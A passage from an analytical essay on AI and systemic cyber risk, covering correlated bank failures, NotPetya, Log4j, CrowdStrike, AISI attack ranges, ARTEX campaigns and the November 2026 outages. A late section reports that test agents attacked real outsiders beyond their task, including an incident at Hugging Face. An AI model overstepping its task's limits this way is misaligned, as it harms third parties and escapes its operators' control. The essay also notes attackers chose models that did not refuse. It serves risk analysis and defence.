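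Faster patching can itself disrupt services. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, Americans lost access to several digital services, including online banking. The Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn't Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* attributes the banking outages to a rapid succession of patches for flaws that AI had discovered. The institute, which generally opposes regulation, sees this as a reason to give defenders better tools, and acknowledges that the facts were still incomplete. If its explanation is right, the patches interrupted the services they were meant to protect, as the ESRB had warned hurried patching might.

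Narayanan and Kapoor now partly accept the objection. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, published in September 2026, they write that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular areas such as cybersecurity. They now think it plausible that AI agents will upset the balance between attack and defence. Though not certain, they consider the evidence strong enough for urgent action. They single out cyberattacks because agents can carry them out without human help. They still want governments to deal with specific risks one at a time, and still think the damage will depend heavily on society's response.

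By November, Kapoor expected that AI could give attackers a temporary advantage over the next few years, according to Mediafax, because automated tools can speed up the search for flaws while defences need time to adapt. If so, delaying a model's wider release has a benefit that the 2024 essay gave little weight to, since defenders who get the model first could use the time to fix flaws.

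## Whether misuse at scale differs in kind from many separate harms

People in all four camps talk about harm "at scale", but the phrase covers several things. Attackers with a frontier model may make more attempts, one cause may disable many organisations at once, one failure may cause others, or failures may come faster than anyone can repair them. More attempts increase harm roughly in proportion, so if ten times as many fraudsters each cheat one pensioner, the losses are about ten times as large. The other three can make the harm far larger than the number of attempts would suggest, or concentrate it in a single week.

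### One hundred banks

In an invented example, a country has 100 banks, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of being closed by an attack, independently of the others. On average, one bank closes each year. The chance that exactly k banks close in a year is C(100, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(100, k) is the number of groups of k banks among the 100. Adding this up for every k from 10 to 100 gives a chance of about one in 13 million that ten or more banks close in the same year.

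In a second country, 50 of the 100 banks run the same program. Each year there is a 2 percent chance that an attacker finds a flaw in it and closes all 50. No bank can be closed any other way. The average is still one closure a year, because 2 percent of 50 is one. But the chance of ten or more closures in a year is 2 percent, roughly 260,000 times as high as in the first country.

The second country would usually look safer. No bank closes there in 98 years out of 100, compared with about 37 years out of 100 in the first country, and it has a two-in-three chance of going 20 years without a closure. A supervisor who judged the danger by past incidents might therefore worry less about the second country, even though it faces the greater disaster. This is one reason financial authorities pay attention to shared software even when few attacks have spread.

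Real banks fall between these extremes. They share some programs but set them up differently, and some patch sooner than others. If four in five of the banks with the shared program had already fixed the flaw, the attack would close 10 banks instead of 50.

### Repairs when everything fails at once

Suppose it takes specialists a week to restore a closed bank, and the country has enough specialists to restore five banks a week. If 50 banks close at different times over many years, each is closed for one week, and the total loss is 50 bank-weeks. If they all close on the same day, the first five are closed for one week, the next five for two, and so on up to ten weeks for the last five. The total is then 5 × (1 + 2 + … + 10), or 275 bank-weeks, although the number of closures and the work needed to restore each bank are the same.

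More generally, if n banks close at the same time and specialists can restore c of them a week, the loss is n/2 × (n/c + 1) bank-weeks. When specialists restore five banks a week, doubling the closures from 50 to 100 raises the loss from 275 to 1,050. With 50 closures, doubling the number of specialists reduces the loss from 275 to 150. If most banks have patched and only 10 close, the loss is 15 even without the extra specialists. Partial protection can therefore be worth more than it seems, since cutting closures by 80 percent cuts the loss by about 95 percent.

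Limited repair capacity also raises the average loss. The country with independent banks loses about one bank-week a year. The country with the shared program has the same average number of closures but loses 2 percent of 275, or 5.5 bank-weeks a year. Multiplying the expected number of closures by the length of a typical closure would underestimate the second country's loss by a factor of more than five.

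The calculation leaves out that a bank closed for ten weeks probably loses more customers per week than one that reopens after a few days, which would increase the loss. It also leaves out that staff may be able to serve some customers by hand, which would reduce it. The ESRB adds that an overloaded bank, with too few people to investigate intrusions, must either leave attackers in its systems for longer or let software respond immediately, which could interrupt the services it is trying to protect.

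### Contagion and the reproduction number

Correlated failures have a common cause, whereas in contagion each failure can cause others. Epidemiologists measure contagion with the reproduction number R, the average number of people each infected person infects. If R is 0.5, one case leads on average to half a case, then a quarter, then an eighth, and the total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 2. For any R below 1, one case leads on average to 1/(1 − R) cases in all, including the first. An R of 0.9 gives 10 cases and an R of 0.99 gives 100. When R is just below 1, a small reduction can therefore prevent a large share of cases. Reducing R from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the total, from 10 to 5.

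The sum has no limit when R is above 1. With an R of 2, the tenth round of infections after the first case would contain 1,024 new cases, and the twentieth more than a million. Real outbreaks stop growing because people become immune, avoid each other or get treatment. If half the people whom a patient would have infected are already immune, an R of 2 falls to 1. An outbreak can also die out early if the first few patients happen to infect nobody. An R above 1 therefore makes a large epidemic possible but not certain.

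The number of attempts matters less than whether the pathogen spreads. Ten separate releases of a pathogen with an R (the average number of people each case infects) of 0.5, each initially infecting one person, would lead to about 20 cases. A single release of one with an R of 2 could lead to millions. Victims of a chemical weapon do not poison others. A model that helped people make chemical weapons could still cause many deaths, but the harm would grow roughly in line with the number of attacks unless casualties overwhelmed the hospitals.

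Computer programs can spread in a similar way if each infected machine infects others. Bank runs can also spread this way, when one bank's failure frightens the customers of the next. R is much harder to estimate for a bank run than for a virus, because it depends on rumours and on whether people believe the government will protect their deposits.

### NotPetya

Three past events, none caused by AI, involved these properties in different combinations. On 27 June 2017, a group in Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a program that made computers unusable by encrypting their data. It looked like ransomware, but the attackers had not kept track of the decryption codes, so paying the ransom would not recover the data. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, examines NotPetya's effects on companies and their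 customers.

The attackers hid NotPetya in an accounting program that many Ukrainian firms used for tax reporting. Through this shared software, it infected most companies operating in Ukraine, including subsidiaries of multinationals, and through them it reached offices around the world. It spread between computers without human help. It used a tool stolen from the US National Security Agency to enter machines that lacked a particular Microsoft patch, then collected passwords there that gave it access to patched machines. A company could therefore lose patched computers because it had left one unpatched.

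Crosignani and colleagues identified eight listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia that NotPetya hit directly and for which they had data on suppliers and customers. Those companies reported total costs of about $1.8 billion, from $15 million at the advertising firm WPP, whose systems were not fully integrated, to $670 million at the drug maker Merck. Their customers lost a conservatively estimated $7.3 billion, four times the direct losses, and most of that fell on customers with few alternative suppliers.

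Recovery times varied. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days, while its staff handled about 80 percent of the usual volume by hand. Staff at a European subsidiary of FedEx were still using manual processes six weeks after the attack.

The losses grew as they spread to direct customers, but they seem to have stopped there. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect on the customers' own customers. The direct customers used their cash reserves and bank credit lines to maintain investment and employment despite lower profits. But the banks supplied much of this cushion, and an attack that also closed them would have removed it.

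Crosignani and colleagues also left out companies in Ukraine, where the damage was worst, as well as government agencies and hospitals, because they did not have the same data for them. Their results are good evidence that a large cyberattack need not cause a chain of failures among big international companies, but they provide little evidence about whether NotPetya impaired Ukraine's economy, which it was meant to cripple.

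### Log4j

Log4j is free software that records what other programs are doing. Volunteers maintain it, and developers have built it into thousands of products. In 2013 the volunteers accepted a feature with a flaw that nobody reported until November 2021. The flaw was easy to exploit and gave an attacker extensive control of a computer. After it became public on 9 December 2021, US government analysts rated its severity at 10.0, the highest possible score.

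*Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, describes how hard it was to respond. Security staff had to check hundreds of millions of devices, but there was no list of the products that contained Log4j. The volunteers published a fix on 10 December, then had to correct further flaws that researchers found on 14, 18 and 28 December. Five days after the disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts per second to exploit the original flaw, although some came from researchers looking for vulnerable machines.

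No one has a reliable figure for the total cost of Log4j. One US government department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, about a year's full-time work for 16 people. The work delayed other projects, including repairs to other flaws, and contributed to burnout among security staff. In terms of the imaginary banks example, Log4j used up repair capacity even at organisations that attackers never entered.

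Yet by July 2022, the Cyber Safety Review Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure that had used the Log4j flaw. To the board's surprise, attackers had exploited it less than many experts predicted. The board warned that the evidence was poor because many organisations did not record such attacks and few had to report them. Some ransomware groups did use the flaw, and the board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer, so the event had no clear end date.

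Organisations can share a flaw without all failing at once, as Log4j shows, but the invented example of the 50 banks treats the two as the same thing. The Log4j flaw did not shut anything down by itself. An attacker still had to find a vulnerable organisation, get in and do something harmful there, while defenders worked through weekends and holidays to fix the flaw. The board does not say how much each of these factors contributed.

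### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software that crashed Windows computers. No attacker was involved. The crashes had a common cause but did not spread from one computer to another. The update affected 8.5 million devices, according to *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices* (Doan and Day, 2024).

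The CrowdStrike outage affected less than 1 percent of Windows computers, but these included machines at many of the largest US companies. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates that the outage hit 125 of the 500 largest, including all six airlines on the list. It puts losses at about $860 million for the airlines, $1.9 billion for healthcare companies and only $36 million for 130 manufacturers combined. The $5.4 billion total excludes Microsoft. Parametrix's chief executive put worldwide losses at up to $15 billion, according to the technology site Neowin. These are early estimates from a company that sells insurance against such outages, and it published the $5.4 billion figure within five days.

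Recovery was fairly quick for most customers. CrowdStrike said more than 97 percent of its Windows sensors, the copies of its software on customers' computers, were back online by 24 July, according to ITPro's *Millions of devices bricked and $5.4 billion in losses*. Parametrix found that industries that relied on physical computers took longer to recover than those using cloud services. The cause was known and no one was trying to obstruct the repairs. After a deliberate attack, staff would also have to work out what the attackers had changed and whether they still had access.

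The CrowdStrike outage came closer to causing a systemic failure in air travel than in finance, though air travel recovered. The FCA, which regulates the conduct of Britain's financial firms, reports in *CrowdStrike outage* that the effects on the firms it supervises varied but that there was "minimal consumer harm". It says some firms responded well because they had followed its rules on preparing for disruptions. In contrast, all the large US airlines suffered losses at once, so a traveller could not avoid the problem simply by choosing a competitor.

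The Bank of England's *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework* attributes the danger from such disruptions to the structure of the financial system and to how institutions behave when something goes wrong. On that view, the same software fault could do more damage if it stopped a central payment system or if frightened institutions stopped dealing with each other. NotPetya, Log4j and CrowdStrike did not test this. They are evidence that large shared failures happen and that organisations can often absorb them, but three well-known cases are too few to show how often organisations would fail to do so.

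### Fraud and accumulated harm

Much misuse of AI involves neither a shared failure nor contagion. Suppose fraudsters use a model to imitate the voices of people's relatives and cheat 100,000 victims out of $1,000 each. The $100 million loss is serious, but one victim's loss does not cause another's, and banks, phone companies and the police keep working. The harm is additive rather than systemic, and ordinary remedies such as refunds and prosecutions may be enough.

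One reply is that separate harms can also add up to wear a system down. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts two ways AI might lead to the collapse of civilisation. In the "decisive" version, a single event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine, causes the catastrophe. In the "accumulative" version, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken institutions until they collapse under a shock they could once have survived. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up to a major effect.

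Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with an imagined world in 2040. Criminals break into household devices and steal identities on a large scale, and what first looked like isolated break-ins turns out to be a general loss of security. Fake images and messages make it hard to know what is true, governments expand surveillance, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. This is a thought experiment, not a forecast, and collapse is much more extreme than the impairment of one system. But the same reasoning can apply on a smaller scale, for example to a bank's fraud department.

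Suppose the department can resolve 1,000 cases a month. If 900 arrive each month, it resolves them all and the harm does not accumulate. If a new model helps criminals raise the number to 1,100, the backlog grows by 100 cases a month and reaches 1,200 after a year, so a new victim waits more than a month for help. A rise of only 22 percent in cases is enough to make the department fall steadily behind. If overwork then causes a tenth of the investigators to leave, capacity drops to 900 and the backlog grows twice as fast.

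The ESRB describes a similar process for whole banks. Even if no attack succeeded, continual attacks could force a bank to spend more and more on security, which would take money from its main business and reduce its profits. Shareholders might lose confidence, and the bank would be less able to survive an unrelated problem such as a recession.

The weakness of the accumulative argument is that it is hard to tell when enough harm has accumulated. Kasirzadeh says that small disruptions become dangerous once they pass critical thresholds. The paper suggests setting these thresholds using past experience, expert opinion and continuous monitoring, but leaves their values to other work. Without those values, almost any common harm could count as a step towards collapse. The literature review by Uuk and colleagues also describes systemic risks from AI as mostly gradual, but it is not independent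 support because Kasirzadeh co-wrote it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas people who notice things deteriorating protest, pass laws or stop using a product. Jedlička makes the same criticism of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025), which describes people slowly losing influence over the economy, culture and politics as AI systems outperform them. The criticism is slightly too strong in Kasirzadeh's case, since that paper's scenario includes recoveries and citizens who resist surveillance, though the recoveries do not last and the resistance leads governments to watch people more closely.

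Past cyber incidents support both sides. After NotPetya, customers of the companies it had hit were more likely to find additional suppliers, which should have made them less vulnerable to the next attack. After Log4j, security staff were exhausted and had fallen behind on other repairs, which may have made their organisations more vulnerable. Jedlička acknowledges that public reactions don't always help, and gives the example of a run on a sound bank.

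The bank could shrink its fraud department's backlog by hiring more investigators or delaying suspicious payments, but it might not do so if victims bore most of the losses. It can at least find out whether harm is accumulating by checking whether unresolved cases rise from month to month, which a count of new cases alone would not show.

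## How much AI adds to cyberattacks, and whether attackers or defenders gain first

Shared software and overworked repair teams can turn separate attacks into a systemic problem. The risk AI adds depends on how much more it lets attackers do and whether it helps defenders as much. The evidence comes from laboratory tests, counts of software flaws and reports of real attacks. The laboratory tests give the most precise results, but their conditions are the least like those in a working bank.

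### AISI's simulated attacks

AISI tests models in two ways. Capture-the-flag challenges test one skill at a time by having the model find and exploit a planted flaw to retrieve hidden text. In a cyber range, a simulated computer network, the model has to carry out a whole attack in which each step depends on earlier ones.

Before April 2025, no model could complete the hardest capture-the-flag challenges. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Aldasoro and colleagues cite slightly later AISI results of 68.6 percent for Mythos and 71.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI's two figures for Mythos differ by more than the later scores for Mythos and GPT-5.5, so the challenges don't show which model is better.

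AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22, while the next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The Decoder, a technology site, reports that GPT-5.5 later averaged about 22 steps and took over the whole network in some attempts.

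*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that by mid-May, a newer version of Mythos had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. With only ten attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck, because a model with a true success rate of 45 percent would finish three or fewer about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of improvement because no model had completed that range before.

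Both ranges were easier to attack than a well-run company's real network. The Last Ones gave the model access to the network from the start. No staff watched for intruders, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It simulates the network of an imaginary research company, with separate sections for office work, administration and research. It has software that blocks suspicious activity and no planted route to the target. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models gained control of the research section in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The successful models designed experiments and built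 their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in computation, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a figure of just over five hours, presumably for a single fast run.

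Zero Energy still had no people responding to the attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and could not run one of Windows' main protections inside the simulation. The network was small and used no cloud services, which is unusual today, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI nevertheless calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve it.

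Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the network's design, says the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC also says the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Both points seem right, but the first offers some comfort only to organisations like a large bank with security staff working overnight, not to a small hospital without them.

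AISI also tracks the length of tasks that models can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months (Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*). The change raises the implied growth over a year from about threefold to about sixfold. AISI warns that such measures predict performance inexactly, because models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly but easily complete others that people find hard.

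### Flaws found, confirmed and patched

Anthropic says Mythos found thousands of serious zero-days, but that claim alone does not show how many the software's makers have confirmed by reproducing them, or how many they have patched. A finding makes users safer only after the maker patches the flaw and users install the patch.

The sixfold rise in monthly Firefox fixes is better evidence, because the browser's developers decided that those flaws were worth correcting. But Aldasoro and colleagues counted fixes of every severity and from every source, so the rise does not show how many of the flaws Mythos found. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that Mythos had exposed. That spending suggests the bank did not think most of the flaws were false alarms.

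Other defenders report finding fewer flaws but also fixing them. Two experts quoted in Khaleej Times' *AI cyberattacks threaten global banking networks with unprecedented fraud* (2026) say a Microsoft research paper of 2 December describes 266 previously unknown flaws found with AI, all since patched. AISI spent two weeks using several frontier models to search a test copy of its own research platform for flaws. It found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

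Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to figures from the security firm Qualys in Khaleej Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (2026). The same article quotes Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, another security firm, who counted 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026. Attackers are known to have used 1,363 of them, or about 1.4 percent.

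That percentage can fall without anyone becoming safer. If researchers used AI to disclose twice as many flaws and attackers kept using the same number, it would halve. The count of 1,363 is more useful, although it leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. It also doesn't measure damage, since one flaw in a program that thousands of banks use could matter more than a hundred flaws in obscure programs.

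### What time to exploit measures

Time to exploit is the time between public disclosure of a flaw and its first confirmed use in an attack. If AI helps attackers turn patches into exploits faster, this time should shrink. It is probably the most quoted measure of the attackers' advantage, but it has several weaknesses.

The measure of time to first confirmed use includes only flaws that attackers used, and leaves out the many they ignored. It also depends on when a defender first noticed and reported an attack, so better monitoring could shorten the measured time even if attackers were no faster.

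Zero-days also distort the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use by attackers. Suppose attackers first use five flaws 2, 4, 10, 30 and 54 days after disclosure, an average of 20 days. The next year has five flaws with the same delays, plus two zero-days that attackers had used for 40 days before disclosure. Counting each zero-day as minus 40 days reduces the average to less than three days, even though attackers have not become faster at exploiting disclosed flaws. A bank that responded by installing patches sooner would gain no protection against the zero-days. Analysts should therefore count zero-days separately and report the median for the other flaws.

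Time to exploit is also different from the speed of a break-in. The FBI reports that some recent intruders gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target, but they may have used flaws that had been public for years.

### Confirmed and suspected AI-assisted attacks

The FBI's figure comes from its investigation of ARTEX, the clearest case so far of criminals using AI to run attacks. ARTEX is a penetration-testing tool, designed to help security staff find weaknesses in their own networks. It sends its work to other companies' AI models and has none of its own. Its developer published it in July 2026 and withdrew it in October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), various attackers had used it against banks, hospitals, energy companies and governments since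 at least August.

*South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reported in October that attackers had breached at least seven South Korean financial institutions and exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people. The FBI puts the number at about 67,000. President Lee Jae Myung said at the time only that there were signs of AI use in at least some of the attacks, but an FBI advisory a month later attributes the campaign to ARTEX, an AI hacking tool. *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (IBTimes Australia) reports that the institutions lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. It also notes that three hours was the fastest case, not the average.

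A second ARTEX campaign reached its victims through a shared supplier, as financial authorities had feared. The supplier, ConnectWise, sells software to companies that manage other firms' computers. The FBI's advisory says the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 ConnectWise customer accounts, but the bureau's public statement describes only "attempted authentication" against them, according to Yeni Şafak's *FBI warns hackers use AI-powered ARTEX framework to automate attacks*. The weaker wording fits better with *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks* (Arghire, 2026), which reports that hackers linked to the Chinese state targeted hundreds of organisations and gained privileged access to some.

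These cases confirm that attackers use AI, but they give little evidence of what the best models add. On the ARTEX systems that investigators examined, attackers mostly used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which were cheap and did not refuse the work. The FBI found that victims' security software had blocked some attempts to reach central systems. A cheap model was evidently enough against a bank without multifactor authentication, but the attackers might have needed a stronger one against a better-defended bank.

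Several other reports of attackers using AI come from credible bodies but give little detail. India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, warned that AI-assisted attacks had triggered unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). The Jakarta Post lists separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. On 16 November, Google's threat researchers reported that they had for the first time seen hackers use AI both to find flaws and to exploit them without human involvement, according to Dagens PS's *Riksbanken varnar för AI-attacker*, a Swedish news report.

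The security firm SOCRadar says criminals used AI tools to steal data from eight institutions and spent only about $230 on the AI. Investigators found 737,793 payment card numbers on an unprotected server, 400,250 of them still active (TVN24's *Wykradli setki tysięcy numerów kart*). The cost figure comes from SOCRadar alone, and the firm sells protection against such attacks.

In the largest theft, AI use is only suspected. In early November, attackers stole more than €100 million from the French bank Crédit Mutuel Arkéa after getting in through a supplier. The bank's chairman, Julien Carmona, said the attackers very probably had help from advanced AI, Dagens PS reports. He may know more than he can disclose, but a bank's leaders also have a reason to describe their attackers as exceptionally well equipped.

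Khaleej Times includes three other incidents in its article on AI attacks but cites no evidence that AI played a part in them. Attackers stole personal data from another French bank, BRED, on 1 December, and from two investment firms in Singapore at about the same time.

Statistics on data breaches do not settle how much AI adds to cyberattacks. Aldasoro and colleagues note that reported breaches jumped in 2025 and that more of them involved automation rather than human action. But the records are incomplete, and they contain more information about the type of incident than about the tools used, partly because attackers do not report on their own activity.

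### The outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November, a series of failures in the United States led many people to suspect that AI was attacking the country. Social media posts named half a dozen banks. Many of these lists came from Downdetector, a website that collects user complaints. A customer whose transfer to another bank fails may complain about either bank, so the site can't show whose system is down. IBTimes UK's *Are US Banks Under Cyberattack?* reports that U.S. Bank's own systems, for example, were not directly affected.

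The official accounts, as IBTimes UK's *From FAA Flight Halts to NSA Net* (2026) and other news reports give them, describe separate failures:

| Date | What failed | Stated cause | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft's email and office services | A software defect linked to an earlier network upgrade | Microsoft denied that its AI was responsible |
| 13 November | Flight departures across the US, for more than four hours | Too much data traffic for old telecommunications equipment | None in the aviation authority's account |
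| 16 November | Some transactions at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug, with no evidence of an attack | A senator's office blamed faulty patching |
| 17 November | The classified network of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Officials took it offline to install an update and patch | The same office linked the patch to AI-discovered flaws |

*Wait, Why Did Every Major Bank Just Go Down?* (Tangermann, 2026) reports Microsoft's denial. The aviation authority counted about 12,462 cancelled flights that Friday but did not blame all of them on the halt. A summary of the Guardian article *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026) gives more than 18,000 cancellations, perhaps because it covers more days.

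AI is linked to the bank failures indirectly, through the hurried patching that the ESRB had warned about. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team told Forlini that badly installed patches had contributed to the NSA and banking outages. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, gave a similar explanation for his industry's glitches on 24 November (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). JPMorgan mentioned only a bug. A faulty patch could have introduced it, but the bank did not say so, and the head of its regulator called the outage "an isolated incident".

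The volume of patches alone could explain more frequent failures. If one patch in 200 causes an outage, a bank that installs five a month will have an outage about every 40 months. A bank that installs 100 a month will have one about every two months, even if its staff test each patch just as carefully. If they shorten the tests to keep up, outages will be even more frequent.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, ruled out a cyberattack as the cause of the flight disruption, according to dpa-AFX's *US-Geheimdienstkoordinator* (2026). Tangermann's *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (2026) reports that the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said he was 98 percent certain it was not an attack. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was not persuaded, and remarked drily on how many incidents came with a promise that they were not cyberattacks.

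Authorities have a motive to reassure people, since a frightened public might withdraw its money, and regulators asked the affected banks to tell customers not to panic. But the companies' explanations are specific enough for investigators to check. Two of them, Microsoft's defect and the overloaded aviation equipment, involve upgrades or routine work rather than security patches. EconoTimes' *U.S. Outages Test System Resilience as Officials Reject Coordinated Attack* (2026) reports that the White House also blamed separate failures in patching and upgrades.

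Banks sometimes cause outages on purpose. The Dutch bank ING shuts systems down "at the first smell" of trouble because it considers a few hours without a service less risky than an intrusion, its technology chief says in PYMNTS's *ING Warns of Massive Acceleration in AI Attacks on Banks* (2026). BRED also closed its website and app after the December attack and gradually restored them two days later. Customers who can't log in can't tell whether an attack, a precaution or a bad patch is the cause, so public complaints are poor evidence of any of them.

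### Agents that attacked outsiders during tests

AISI had an incident similar to the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. In a small number of test runs, agents with internet access used it against real people in ways their task did not require. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) calls this one of several incidents across the sector in which agents did things their operators had not intended. AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. It was able to resume most of the paused tests by 1 October.

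These incidents do not fit the usual idea of misuse, because nobody set out to harm the victims. The testers had set up targets to find out whether the models could break into computers, but the agents used that skill against the wrong people. A safeguard that screens customers for criminal intent would not have flagged the testers.

They were not simple product faults either, since OpenAI had not sold the agents and Hugging Face was not using them. It is also unclear whether the fault lay in the barrier around the test, the instructions, or the model's tendency to pursue a task beyond its limits. A developer can repair a barrier in a day, but the tendency may appear again in the next test. The nearest category in the EU's Code of Practice is loss of control, although that phrase suggests something much worse than a case in which the developer can still stop its agents.

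The incidents matter for systemic risk because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. When one employee misunderstands the limits of a task, a colleague will probably object, but hundreds of copies of an agent may all misunderstand those limits in the same way and act within the same hour. The incidents are also evidence that models can affect real organisations, not only simulated ones. They are less useful for predicting crime, since few criminals have a developer's computing power or access to unreleased models.

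### Who has the models, and what they cost

How long defenders keep a head start with a new model depends partly on how quickly open-weight models catch up, since anyone can download and run those without the developer's supervision. AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

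If the shorter gap applied to Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, comparable open models would have appeared between August and November. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will match such recent jumps. In November Mowshowitz still saw a very large gap in general ability between open and closed models, so defenders may have longer than AISI's figures suggest. But the attackers who used ARTEX did not need the best models, so keeping those models from criminals would not have protected the South Korean banks.

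Computation has become cheap for both attackers and defenders. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, or about $2.30 per million tokens. Aldasoro and colleagues' July estimate works out to $10 to $20 per million for GPT-5.5. The newer and more capable model therefore seems to cost between a ninth and a quarter as much per token, although the two sources may count repeated text differently.

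A bank could search its own network for the same $168, but that may be the smallest part of its expense, since Bank of America has 4,000 people working on repairs. Attackers don't pay for repairs. They have other costs, such as hiding the stolen money, but cheaper searches probably save them a larger share of their budget. Pontus Johnson, a Swedish professor who co-founded a security company, told Affärsvärlden that attacks have been limited until now because very few people can hack, and fewer want to (quoted in Dagens PS). If he is right, cheap models remove a constraint that protected banks without any effort on their part.

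### Patching speed and old systems

The NCSC advises organisations to deal with flaws "within hours, not days". The November failures suggest the harm that working this fast could cause. Jeff Collins, who runs a technology company, told Forlini that AI finds flaws at machine speed, while fixes are still tested and installed at human speed. A faster model does not remove that delay unless organisations also automate their tests, which is hardest for old systems that few current employees understand.

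Some old systems get no patches because the maker has closed or no longer supports them. The NCSC recommends taking a system offline if staff can't scan, patch or monitor it properly. A company can do this with a forgotten web server, but a country can't do it with its air traffic control equipment. Separating old systems from the rest of the network is often the best remaining option. ING is doing more of this to make attacks harder, and accepts that customers may have to wait longer for new features.

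### Predictions and the data that could test them

Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that he expects the discovery of flaws to rise to a peak and then fall as programmers fix the underlying problems. Those who fear a longer advantage for attackers think that each new model will find flaws the last one missed and that organisations will keep falling behind on repairs.

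A simple example shows why both sides can cite the same figures. Suppose a program contains 10,000 undiscovered flaws. Each month, programmers add 100 and researchers find and fix 1 percent of the total, also 100, so the total stays constant. A new AI model raises the discovery rate to 6 percent, and monthly fixes jump to 600. After a year, about 5,600 flaws remain, and fixes are down to about 340 a month. Eventually the total settles at about 1,700, and fixes return to 100 a month.

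But suppose programmers also start using AI to write code faster and add 600 flaws a month instead of 100. Fixes still jump to 600 a month, but they stay there, and the program still has 10,000 flaws years later. Fixes in the first month are the same in both cases, so a sixfold rise, such as Firefox had, could be the start of either.

The age of newly discovered flaws would help show whether programmers are clearing a backlog or adding to it. If most of the flaws are in code written years ago, programmers are clearing the backlog and the number found should fall, but if most are in recent code, new flaws are replacing the old ones. Software makers know when they wrote each line, so they could publish this data without waiting several years for the trend to emerge.

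Even a nearly flawless program protects only those who install its patches. Regulators could record how long each bank takes to install a patch after its release and compare that with how long attackers take to exploit the flaw it fixes. If banks take two days and attackers take one, defenders are still behind, however many flaws they have fixed. Attacks that reach many organisations through one supplier, as in the ConnectWise case, should be counted separately because they come closest to systemic risk.

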